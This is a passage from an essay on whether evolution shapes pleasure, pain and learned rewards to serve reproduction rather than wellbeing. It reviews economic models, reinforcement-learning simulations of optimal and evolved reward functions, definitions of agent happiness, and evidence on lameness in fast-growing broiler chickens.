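Robson compares such tastes to the scoring system of a chess program. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by the pieces left and where they stood. Although only checkmate wins the game, a program that gave no points for a queen would play badly. A companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), models an animal that repeatedly chooses between gambles whose odds it does not know. In this model, the best that selection could produce is a simple rule of thumb that scores each result by the number of offspring it is expected to lead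 to, and the animal needs no beliefs about probability to use it.

### Pleasures that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong a built-in taste should be. Their agent gets one chance to accept or reject an option, such as a meal that involves some danger. It survives to breed with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, and it estimates each probability from an imperfect signal. It gets 1 unit of utility if it survives to breed and 0 if it doesn't. Accepting also gives it a bonus y, which may be positive, negative or zero.

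Call the true difference Δ = p − q, and call the agent's estimate of that difference δ. The agent eats when

y + δ > 0

To maximize its fitness, the agent should eat whenever the evidence makes Δ positive on average. If it interprets its signals flawlessly, δ already equals that average, so the best bonus is zero and the agent should value only success. Any pleasure in eating for its own sake would only lead it to accept meals that reduced its chance of breeding.

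Samuelson and Swinkels assume that real agents are cruder, and apply the same rule to reliable and unreliable signals alike. The best bonus then satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true advantage of eating in cases where the agent, after counting the bonus, is indifferent between eating and not eating. If that average is positive, the agent is turning down too many good meals, and a slightly larger bonus would help. If it is negative, the bonus is too large.

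In one example, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of q is a useless random number between 0 and 1. The agent is undecided when its estimate of q equals p + y. Since the estimate cannot exceed 1, p must then lie between 0 and 1 − y, and its average is (1 − y)/2. Setting that average equal to the true q of 1/3 gives y = 1/3, so eating should be worth a third as much to the agent as breeding. This bonus raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time with no bonus.

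Pleasure is a poor measure of how good something is, even for fitness, because the bonus depends on the mistakes the agent would make in close calls. If an animal fully understood why food mattered, selection would have no reason to make food enjoyable. An urge should be strongest where the agent's own reasoning is least informative. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of trying not to cough at a dinner party after water has gone down the wrong way. People rarely have good evidence that they should not cough, and the urge is close to irresistible.

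Fear can be out of proportion to danger for a similar reason. Suppose that crossing a swamp full of poisonous snakes kills one time in a thousand and otherwise gives no sign of danger. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in a thousand and otherwise makes the eater sick. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who eats it will almost certainly live to learn from the mistake. Someone who crosses the swamp every day learns nothing until a bite kills them, and the chance of that over a thousand crossings is 63%. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when a person believes the swamp is safe, and if the belief is right, the person suffers the fear for no benefit.

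Temptation is the paper's main subject. If an agent judges the risks of a hunt fairly well but is bad at judging whether to eat food already in front of it, it needs a stronger push towards visible food. In another of the paper's examples, the best design gives a bonus of 1/8 for eating in either case and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing visible food. A diner who looks at a steak and orders the salad is then worse off than if there had been no steak. This conflict improves the agent's choices, though a designer who cared about the diner would count it as a drawback. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that the conflict is not an evolutionary error and does not depend on a mismatch with the modern world.

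The penalty depends on a restriction in the model, however. The agent eats because of the 3/8 gap between eating and refusing. A bonus of 3/8 for eating visible food, with no penalty for refusing it, would produce the same behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels allow only one bonus for eating, which is the same in all circumstances, so only a penalty can provide the extra incentive.

Rayo and Robson study an agent that reasons correctly but lacks the information that selection has built up. Suppose that an animal has to decide how much fat to store for the winter, and that its fitness falls with the square of its distance from the ideal amount. The experience of its ancestors points to 10 units. This year's weather, which the animal can see, points to 4. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is three quarters of the way from 4 to 10, or 8.5. An animal that cared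 only about offspring would go by the weather and store 4. The following utility function corrects it:

U = F − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

Here F is fitness, x is the amount stored, s is the ancestral figure of 10, and λ is the ancestral evidence's share of the total precision. Since λ is 3/4 here, the fraction in brackets is 3. The animal dislikes departing from 10 for its own sake, weighs that dislike against the evidence from the weather, and stores exactly 8.5.

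As λ approaches 1, the inborn feeling dominates. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where people worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are more dangerous overall. Strong fear of polar bears does little harm to fitness because there are few good reasons to approach one. Crossing a river is often worthwhile, so that decision depends more on the hiker's own judgement. The same mathematics allows effort to feel more or less burdensome when the actual burden is the same. A ten-kilometre walk can feel easier with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

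These results complicate the inner reading, which takes people's love of food and sex for their own sake as a sign that selection failed to pass on its target. In the models, an agent that loves food for its own sake is the best available design for fitness, because the agent does not know everything that could be learned from its ancestors' survival. Rayo and Robson single out contraception, however, as one of the changes that may have made this kind of design bad for fitness.

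### Happiness with a floor and a ceiling

None of these models limits how intense a feeling can be. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) adds such a limit, and its model has more implications than the others for how often an animal would be happy.

The agent in Rayo and Becker's model is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. It chooses how to search, and its harvest is the average for that kind of search plus or minus some luck. Its happiness depends on the harvest. The model has two constraints. First, happiness has a floor and a ceiling, set at 0 and 1, because a finite brain can produce only so much reward. Second, the agent cannot tell two choices apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount ε, so it picks at random among the choices it cannot distinguish from the best.

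The agent could still find the best search under either constraint alone. If it could notice any difference in happiness, however tiny, any happiness function that rose with the harvest would lead it there. If happiness had no limits, selection could make it rise so steeply that even small differences in harvest felt large. Under both constraints, selection favors using the limited range of happiness where it helps the agent choose.

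Let f₁(h) be the probability density of a harvest h under the best search, and f₀(h) its density under the worst search that the agent still confuses with the best. If V(h) is the happiness function, the difference in expected happiness is

∫ V(h)[f₁(h) − f₀(h)] dh

Setting V at 1 wherever f₁ is larger and at 0 wherever f₀ is larger makes this as large as possible. Rayo and Becker assume that luck follows a single-peaked curve, such as a bell curve, so the two densities cross only once. The best happiness function is therefore a step, with the agent as happy as it can be above a threshold and as unhappy as it can be below it. As ε shrinks, the threshold approaches the average harvest from the best available search.

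Suppose, for example, that ε is 0.05, luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and the best search yields 10 units on average. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 for no harvest to 1 for a harvest of 40, the agent could not feel the difference between searches that averaged 8 and 10. With a step at 10, it could distinguish the best search from any that averaged less than about 9.5.

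Now the forest becomes richer, and the best search yields 20. If the threshold stayed at 10, the agent would be happy about 98% of the time, but it would become careless, because any search that averaged more than about 16.4 would feel as good as the best one. If the threshold rises to 20, the agent becomes choosy again. But because luck is as likely to be bad as good, it is happy only about half the time, as it was before the fruit doubled.

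This example clearly illustrates premise 3. The agent with the moving threshold gathers roughly 9% more fruit than the agent with the fixed one, but is happy about half as often. Selection would favour the moving threshold for the extra fruit, but a designer who cared about the agent would almost certainly choose the fixed one, which would make the agent happier and still leave it eating far better than it did before.

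The moving threshold takes away the joy of a rich forest, but it also takes away most of the misery of a poor one. If the best search fell from 10 to 5, an agent whose threshold stayed at 10 would be happy only about 8% of the time, while an agent whose threshold fell to 5 would again be happy about half the time.

To keep the threshold in the right place, the agent has to estimate what it could have achieved. It can use its own past harvests, and in Rayo and Becker's simplest case, today's threshold is just yesterday's harvest. It can also use its neighbours' harvests, which indicate whether the whole group has had a good day. Suppose the agent gathered 10 yesterday while its neighbours averaged 12, and today it gathers 13 while they average 16. Their gain of 4 suggests that conditions improved by 4, so its threshold is 14, and it is unhappy with 13 even though that beats yesterday. If the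 neighbours stay at 16 tomorrow, the agent will have got used to their success and its threshold will fall to 13.

An agent that understood all this might slack off today to have a lower threshold tomorrow. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not realise how far they will adapt, which keeps them working. Alternatively, the threshold may depend on what a person could have achieved, so that slacking off would not lower it.

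The sharp step is a simplification. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker suppose that the body has an ideal middling level of happiness and that departures from it are harmful. The step can then become a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest around the threshold, and the reference point still moves. *The pursuit of happiness* reports that relative rewards also help simulated learners that lack the two constraints. Measuring how fully real people adapt requires surveys.

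### The price of a false alarm

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine, explains a different kind of unpleasantness in *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018). He argues that fear, pain, coughing and vomiting should often occur when nothing is wrong, just as a good smoke detector sometimes goes off because of toast.

An animal hears a rustle that might be a predator. Fleeing costs it 1 unit of fitness, whether or not anything is there, and makes it completely safe. Staying costs it 100 units if there is a predator and nothing if there isn't. If the probability of a predator is p, the expected cost of staying is 100p, and fleeing is better whenever

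100p > 1

Nesse puts the loss at 100 calories for fleeing and 10,000 for an attack, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the risk of attack is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 alarms in 100 are false, and each one is unpleasant. The share of all alarms that are false would be lower than the 99% Nesse implies, because some rustles are much more suspicious than others. If the risk behind the alarms ranged evenly from 1% to 21%, the average would be 11%, and 89 alarms in 100 would be false.

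The fitness lost by fleeing includes energy and feeding time. The terror does not count, except where it affects the animal's health or behaviour. Suppose that a benevolent designer thought each episode of terror as bad as losing 4 units of fitness. The designer would then count each alarm as a loss of 5 units, the threshold would rise to 5%, and the animal would no longer feel alarm when the chance of an attack was between 1% and 5%. But the same designer might also count the attack as a greater loss, since being eaten hurts and ends whatever good life the animal had left. That would push the threshold back down. The number of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence for the welfare reading than it seems. The designer would instead question whether an alarm has to feel so bad to work.

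Getting rid of bad feelings altogether would be a mistake. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, describe Gabby Gingras, who was born unable to feel pain. As a toddler she permanently scratched one of her corneas with her fingers and cracked most of her teeth by chewing on plastic toys. But Nesse notes that bodily defences are often stronger than the situation requires, which helps to explain why doctors can often suppress them safely. Sometimes they can't, as when a patient gets pneumonia because drugs suppressed a useful cough after surgery. The medical evidence suggests that people suffer somewhat more than they need to, although the excess may have been smaller for foragers without doctors.

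Nesse has drawn a much broader conclusion elsewhere. A review of his book on psychiatry, *Randolph M. Nesse, Good Reasons for Bad Feelings*, quotes him as writing that selection maximised reproduction "at enormous costs to human happiness". The smoke-detector principle cannot show that the harm is that large, because it gives the best moment to sound the alarm but does not specify how loud the alarm must be.

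### From better choices to better lives

All of these models describe an animal in the environment that shaped its feelings. For Rayo and Becker, that environment is the world of ancestral hunter-gatherers, and they say their approach is relevant today only to the extent that people still have the adaptations that arose there. Burnham and Phelan go further, claiming that in such an environment nothing that feels good harms fitness and nothing that feels bad improves it. On their account, crack cocaine is enjoyable and dental visits are unpleasant because the world has changed faster than people's brains.

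Their own best example does not fit this scheme. They quote women in labour, one who wanted to die and another who thought of jumping out of a window. Labour is essential to reproduction, and it was painful long before drugs or dentistry were invented. The models can accommodate it, because selection acts on the whole balance of pleasure and pain that leads people to have children, and that decision is made months before labour begins. For the welfare reading, labour is a better case than cocaine because its pain can't be blamed on a modern invention.

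Burnham and Phelan mainly criticize welfare economics, which values a policy by how much people would pay for its effects. If someone would pay $2 for something that costs $1, economists count the extra dollar as a benefit. Burnham and Phelan object that selection shaped what people want in ways that spread genes. People get used to what they have bought, crave things that harm them, enjoy seeing rivals fail, and care too little about the distant future. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point more briefly when they deny that "since sex is fun, it must be good for you".

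That much seems right, but the argument doesn't support Burnham and Phelan's stronger conclusion that welfare economics is of little use for judging how well a society is doing. If selection shaped wants for the sake of reproduction, people can want things that don't improve their wellbeing, but it doesn't follow that they usually do. A thirsty person who wants water is generally right to want it, and the models predict that wants and wellbeing will often agree in this way, because staying alive and uninjured helps both reproduction and wellbeing.

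A harder problem is that the models describe a signal that guides choice, which may not be a feeling. Robson and Robalino distinguish three things that economists might mean by utility: a convenient description of what someone chooses, a real quantity of brain activity that drives the choice, or brain activity that drives the choice and is also pleasure. They argue for the second and only tentatively suggest the third. If the signal does not match the feeling, we could learn little about wellbeing even from a correct theorem about the signal.

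Even if the signal is a feeling, its scale is a problem. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) argues that fitness and utility differ in kind. Fitness always measures an organism's tendency to leave offspring, so biologists can compare it between organisms, or before and after a change. Utility in standard economic theory only represents a set of preferences, and multiplying every utility by ten, or adding a hundred to each, represents the same preferences equally well. If someone's preferences change, the theory therefore offers no way to tell whether that person is better off than before.

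Schulz allows that the numbers might mean more in some cases. If utility measured felt pleasure, the resting state of the brain's pleasure centres could serve as zero and the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure as the unit. Rayo and Becker need something like this. Their comparison between a poor forest and a rich one makes sense because the same brain, with the same minimum and maximum happiness, is happy half the time in both.

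But they never specify how bad the floor feels or how good the ceiling feels. They set the two at 0 and 1 for convenience, and any other finite pair would give the same result. One population's feelings might run from agony to mild relief, and another's from mild contentment to joy. If both had the same sensitivity and the same moving threshold, they would search for fruit in the same way and leave the same number of young. Selection would favour neither, unless one kind of brain needed less energy to run. A benevolent designer would strongly prefer the second population, but the mathematics doesn't show which of the two real animals resemble.

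## Simulations in which reward is chosen to serve fitness

The economists' models leave out most of the process of learning, but a computer simulation can include it. A researcher writes a small artificial world, puts a learning program (the agent) in it, gives the agent a reward function, and measures its fitness over a lifetime. The researcher repeats this with thousands of reward functions to find which one produces the highest fitness and how much reward the agent collects.

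### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two quantities that machine learning usually treats as one. Fitness is a score for a whole life, and reward is the signal from which the agent learns. The designer looks for the reward function r that gives the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, which depends on the reward function and a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. During each life, the agent searches for behaviour that earns reward. Across lives, an outer search looks for the reward function that makes this learning most useful for fitness, as in the reward reading.

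One candidate reward function rewards the agent whenever its fitness goes up. Since the outer search includes that candidate, the function the search selects can't do worse. The experiments test whether any other candidate does better.

In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary from life to life. The agent gains one unit of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and each meal prevents hunger for one step. It can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Drinking does not directly add fitness. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a reward value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

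Many of the reward functions beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and every one that did so penalised thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1.0 for having just eaten. The gap of 0.04 between the two hungry states was close to ideal. With a much larger penalty for thirst, agents stayed well hydrated but ate too little.

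*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, has a more dramatic example. A bird lives among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it without going there. The bird plans its route using a map built from experience, but the map wrongly marks places where the bird once found a worm as still having one. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm on average, because it got stuck. A bird that moved at random caught about 61. A bird with the best reward function, which gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large one to doing things it had not done recently (0.989), caught about 409.

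Fitness makes a poor reward here because the agent has limits. If a bird could remember where it had already looked, it wouldn't need a taste for novelty. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with a long enough life, a stable world and a good enough learning method would eventually learn the fittest behaviour from a reward equal to fitness. A short-lived agent needs a reward that helps it learn quickly. They also cite work by Samuelson and Swinkels, in which agents needed a built-in taste for food only because the agents misread the evidence.

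Another of their experiments shows how something like play can serve fitness. The agent's world contains two boxes, which stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life and then begin to hold food. Under the best reward function, opening a box is slightly less unpleasant than just being hungry. The agent therefore spends its youth opening empty boxes and can feed itself as soon as the food arrives.

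The best reward function in the original search was only the best of the 3,240 tried. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) ran an evolutionary search over small programs and found a reward function that beat it on the Hungry-Thirsty task.

These results support the claim that the reward that best serves fitness can differ from fitness itself, but they do not show that such a reward makes the agent worse off. The Hungry-Thirsty winner is hungry for most of its life, so most of its rewards are slightly negative. The successful bird never gets a negative reward, because both terms of its reward are zero or above. Someone designing for the agent's own sake would care a good deal whether it explores because familiar places are mildly unpleasant, like the first agent, or because unfamiliar ones are interesting, like the second.

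### Agents that compare

*The pursuit of happiness*, by Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan, applies the same method to two familiar human complaints: people get used to what they have, and they compare it with something better. Its agents learn from the reward function

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The objective reward r is what the designer wants the agent to collect, such as 1 for each step at the food. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, so the second term shrinks as the agent gets used to a good thing. The designer sets the aspiration level ρ, which is a fixed standard. The three weights set how much each term matters. As a simplification, the paper assumes that f is also the agent's happiness at that moment.

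The search covered 1,330 combinations of weights and a range of aspiration levels, each in 100 versions of a small grid world containing food, poison and traps. It also tuned how fast each agent learned and how often it acted at random, so that a good reward function would not perform badly because of these settings.

In the simplest worlds, the best agents relied on comparison. The paper plots happiness in graphs, but for an agent that only compares, the lifetime total can be calculated as the objective reward collected minus ρ for every step lived. The weight can be set to 1 because multiplying all of this agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change its behaviour. The table compares the best agent of this kind with the best plain agent, whose happiness is its objective reward.

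| World | Steps lived | Plain agent: reward and happiness | Comparing agent: reward | Comparing agent: happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 2,500 | 1,322 | 2,097 | −153 |
| Food stays put but eating moves the agent elsewhere | 12,500 | 383 | 772 | 147 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 2,669 | −1,831 |

In the second world, the comparing agent collected twice as much as the plain agent but was less than half as happy. In the other two worlds, it also collected more, but its total happiness was negative.

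Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. Suppose four squares lie in a row, with food on the last, and all values start at zero. The plain agent gets zero on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one, and it wanders. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on each empty square. It lowers its value for that square, so squares it hasn't tried look better, and it walks straight to the food. It gets only 0.05 per step there, but that is enough to make it stay.

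The same low reward also helps when the food moves. With each step counting 1% less than the last, staying at the food forever would be worth 100 to the plain agent but only 5 to the comparing agent. When the food disappears, the comparing agent's estimate of the value of staying soon falls far enough for it to leave, while the plain agent can spend the rest of its life waiting there. Adding the expectation term lowers the reward further when the food is missing, and it raised the score from 2,669 to 2,846 in the larger world with moving food.

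Part of the loss of happiness follows from the definition, since subtracting 0.9 at every step lowers the total. The experiment shows that an agent can still gain fitness from a reward function that contains this subtraction. As the aspiration level rises, happiness keeps falling, while performance rises and then falls, so agents that aspire to too much are both unhappy and bad at finding food.

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) added a fourth term to the reward function, a penalty for pain. Their agent treats each negative moment of happiness as a possible sign of pain and keeps a running estimate of the probability that it is in pain. They searched 312,130 reward functions in each of two worlds, with two versions of the estimate. In the "normal" version, a bad moment is much more likely if the agent is in pain. In the "chronic" version, bad moments are equally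 likely either way, so the agent learns nothing from them and its estimate stays at about 78%.

When the food moved, the best chronic-pain agent that combined objective reward with expectations scored 4,215, compared with 3,814 for its normal counterpart. Its wellbeing was negative except when it reached the food, when it rose to about zero. Petrowski and Gašić compare this to seeking relief through painkillers or addictive drugs. When the food stayed in one place, chronic-pain and normal agents did equally well.

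This result is less surprising than its clinical name makes it sound. The agent's estimate is stuck at 78%, so the agent loses a fixed amount of reward at every step. Petrowski and Gašić note that this is close to the fixed aspiration level in the earlier simulations. The new experiment shows again that a constant penalty can speed up exploration, but it is not separate evidence that pain itself is useful.

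### When dissatisfaction doesn't help

*The pursuit of happiness* also tests its agents on ten slot machines with different average payouts. Each agent makes 5,000 pulls and tries to collect as much as it can. When the payouts varied widely, a fixed aspiration level raised the average total from 4,384 to 4,649. When all ten machines paid nearly the same, this advantage disappeared. The agent without an aspiration level collected 4,792, and the agent with one collected 4,786. The second agent's aspiration level was 3.5, so its happiness averaged about −2.5 per pull, compared with almost +1 for the first.

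When the payouts drifted constantly, the comparing agent, whose aspiration level was fixed, collected 30,880, less than the plain agent's 32,220. An agent whose aspiration level rose at every pull did best, with 34,609. By the end of its life, its aspiration level was about 26 per pull, although the agent had averaged only about 7, so it grew steadily less happy.

Comparison can also make an agent take longer to reach food. In a larger grid, where food was harder to reach and eating sent the agent back to the start, the agent came to assign the starting area such a low value that it sometimes took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding the expectation term corrected this, because an agent that expects a place to be bad gets a small positive surprise when it is no worse than expected. In a simplified version of this world, lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through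 life raised the comparing agent's score from 132 to 145.

The most important result for the welfare reading is that an agent with no aspiration level did best when the payouts were widely spread and fixed. It used a standard statistical method that counts how often each machine has been tried and adds a bonus to those tried least. It collected 4,876, more than any of the comparing agents, including one with a carefully tuned rising aspiration (4,796). The plain agent explored badly because it relied on occasional random choices, and dissatisfaction made up for that. An agent that tracks its uncertainty has less need of dissatisfaction. The statistical method did worse than the comparing agents after the payouts changed abruptly, because it is not designed for changing payouts.

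So a trade-off between fitness and happiness may depend on how an animal learns. Finding out whether real animals are closer to the plain agent or the statistical one would require evidence from animals. *The pursuit of happiness* suggests that an agent could also avoid this trade-off if a second system detected that things were going well and kept happiness high, but the simulations don't include such a system.

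### Evolution without a score

In all of these experiments a researcher ranks the reward functions and picks the winner, a step that natural selection doesn't have. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed this step in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Their agents move around a walled space, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but none of what its parent learned.

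The inherited part consists of two numbers, a reward for food and a reward for vigorous movement. Both started near zero. Over 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food became clearly positive in all five runs, although nobody had programmed food to be pleasant.

Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected something like fatigue to evolve. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two, where agents rewarded for wasting energy persisted to the end. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that rewarding movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food. When poisonous food that drained energy was added, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food. In a smaller space where food was easy to find, agents lived about 19 times as long and their reward functions hardly changed.

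These runs suggest that selection can leave some feelings undetermined. It tightly constrained the reward for food, but several different rewards for movement and poison were good enough for survival. An animal's unpleasant feelings are therefore weaker evidence that it needed them, and a pleasant feeling may result more from the chance history of a lineage than from any benefit it provides.

Fear also varied between runs in Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, where prey and predators both learn and evolve. Prey inherit rewards, which can be positive or negative, for seeing predators and for seeing other prey. A negative reward for seeing predators, which works like fear, often evolved, and it was stronger when predators had larger mouths and caught prey more easily. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a positive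 reward for seeing predators. These prey also got a strong reward from seeing one another, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected them well enough without fear.

In another run, the prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in groups and one that fled predators and spent more time alone. They coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became more numerous. In a separate test, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained a dangerous amount of energy, and no fear of pits evolved. This is a little surprising, because the agents' reward included no separate penalty for losing energy.

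Other recent simulations let reward functions vary more freely. In Bailey (2025), *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, agents in a simplified ecosystem update their reward functions as they learn. In *Habitats* (2026), the reward functions are short computer programs that evolve over generations. The system trains a new agent on each new program and carries each surviving program and its agent forward unchanged.

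### Whether the agents' happiness means anything

The table of results for the comparing agents has a weakness that affects its main lesson: an agent's lifetime happiness can change without any change in its behaviour. The comparing agent in the first row scored 2,097 and had a lifetime happiness of −153. If we add 0.9 to every reward it receives, which cancels its aspiration level, and start all its estimates at 90 instead of 0, every estimate stays 90 higher throughout the agent's life. (The 90 is 0.9 divided by 1 − 0.99, where 0.99 is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step.) Its choices depend only on which estimate is largest, so it takes the same steps and finds the food at the same moment, but its lifetime happiness rises to +2,097.

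*The pursuit of happiness* reports that comparison cannot be reduced to high starting estimates. That may hold for its more complicated agents, but the two are interchangeable with a fixed aspiration level and this learning rule. A benevolent designer could therefore have achieved the same fitness without the unhappiness by giving the agent high starting estimates for places it had not yet visited. Selection would not favour either version. Rayo and Becker's model also leaves wellbeing undetermined, because it does not specify how bad the lowest level of happiness feels.

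Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that adding a constant to every reward leaves the learning problem unchanged, and they looked for a definition of happiness that would not depend on it. They treat reward as pleasure, and define happiness as the difference between how things turned out and how the agent expected them to turn out:

happiness = r + γV′ − V

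r is the reward just received, V is the agent's earlier estimate of all the reward to come, V′ is its new estimate, and γ is the discount on future reward. On this definition, the two versions of the comparing agent are equally happy at every step, because the extra reward equals the extra expectation.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 at every step and discounts each later step by half. The future is then worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which adds up to 4. An agent that knows this has a happiness of

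2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0

If the agent had estimated the future at only 3, its happiness would be 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, but only until it corrected its estimate. If a coin toss instead decides whether each reward is 4 or 0, the future is still worth 4 on average. The informed agent's happiness is then +2 after a reward of 4 and −2 after a reward of 0, which again averages zero. Only luck and undue pessimism can make an agent happy, and the effects of luck average out to zero. Daswani and Leike prove in general that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero.

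The result resembles the way people get used to good fortune, but it applies equally to misery. An agent that gets −10 at every step, and knows it always will, values its future at −20. Its happiness is −10 − 10 + 20 = 0, the same as that of an agent in permanent bliss. Daswani and Leike would say that the first agent is in pain but not unhappy, which makes their definition hard to accept as a measure of how well a life is going. Counting reward would register steady pain, but it depends on a zero point that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal, a problem that counting surprises avoids.

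Evidence from people doesn't settle which measure is better. Daswani and Leike tested theirs on data from a smartphone game in which more than 18,000 people gambled for points and rated their happiness. Their measure's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, against 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. They call this inconclusive because the gambles were worth close to zero on average, so rewards and surprises were nearly the same. *Subjective functions* (2025), however, interprets the research behind that game as support for the idea that people value good surprises in themselves.

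Neither measure gives any reason to think the agents feel anything. An agent in the smaller grid world is a table of 245 numbers, one for each of five actions on 49 squares, plus a rule for updating them. Daswani and Leike explicitly set consciousness aside, and *The pursuit of happiness* acknowledges that it blurs the distinction psychologists carefully draw between liking something and wanting it. In these programs, "happiness" refers to a number that guides learning, which is one thing a feeling might do in an animal.

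The simulations show that, if the zero point and the starting estimates are fixed, the reward function that best serves fitness can leave a learner with less total reward than one that serves fitness less well. Premise 3 of the welfare reading needs such cases to be possible. The simulations can't establish that animals are built this way, because the researchers chose the learning rule and the short list of feelings that the search could use. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question the assumption in all of these simulations that an agent is something that maximises a single number.

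## Animal breeding, where the selector has a stated goal

Unlike the agents in the simulations, which probably feel nothing, chickens and cows almost certainly feel pain. People have bred them intensively for decades, with stated goals and good records. A breeder chooses which animals become parents, usually by ranking them on a measurable trait such as weight at six weeks. Research stations also keep flocks that nobody has selected since the 1950s, so scientists can raise old and modern strains side by side, which they can't do with wolves or gazelles.

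A breeder is also a real designer, whereas the welfare reading normally relies on an imagined one. But most farm animal breeders wanted cheap meat, milk and eggs, and cared about the animals' wellbeing mainly when it affected costs. A lame chicken can therefore meet the breeder's goal even though a benevolent designer would consider it a failure.

### Chickens that grow too fast for their legs

Broilers are chickens raised for meat. The modern industry dates from 1945, when the "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition began. Breeders later crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial hybrids. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* lists the breeding goals since then as fast growth, more breast muscle and more meat from the same feed. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take 5 or 6. Breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of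 a modern bird's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a line unselected since the 1950s.

Feed also improved over this period. To separate its effect from that of breeding, *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers* (Havenstein, 1994) compared a 1957 strain with a 1991 strain on the typical diets of both years. Genes accounted for 85 to 90% of the increase in weight. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) used the same design with a newer strain. By the breeders' own standard, selection succeeded. In a third experiment, at the University of Alberta, three strains ate the same modern feed, and after 56 days the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 and the 2005 birds 4,202.

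Many of the birds walked badly. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues had trained vets score the walking of about 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks, roughly three days before slaughter, on a scale from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or higher, and 3.3% could hardly walk or could not stand. Studies with painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 or higher can be in pain. The national figures were probably worse, because only companies that volunteered took part and the sample had too few of the birds that farms keep longer after sending part of the flock to slaughter. Those birds tend to walk worse.

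Scores varied greatly between flocks. At one company, only 8.5% of birds scored 3 or above on the first visit, compared with between 23% and 30% at each of the other four. Knowles and colleagues estimated how much each of several factors changed a flock's average score when the others stayed the same. Multiplying each estimate by the factor's range on the farms gives a rough idea of its possible effect.

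| Factor | Range in the survey | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Age at scoring | 28 to 56 days | 1.34 worse in the oldest flocks |
| Daily darkness | 0 to 8.5 hours | 0.67 better with the most darkness |
| Whole wheat in the diet | 0 to 30% | 0.51 better with the most wheat |
| Crowding | 15.9 to 44.8 kg of bird per square metre | 0.38 worse in the most crowded flocks |
| Breed | All of one major breed or all of the other | 0.24 between the breeds |

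Both breeds are the result of decades of selection for growth, so the small difference between them can't reveal how much lameness that selection caused. Knowles and colleagues also think that several of the other factors affect lameness through growth. Birds eat little or nothing in the dark, and they digest whole wheat more slowly. On this account, selection gave the birds the capacity to grow very fast, and feed and lighting determine how much of that capacity they use.

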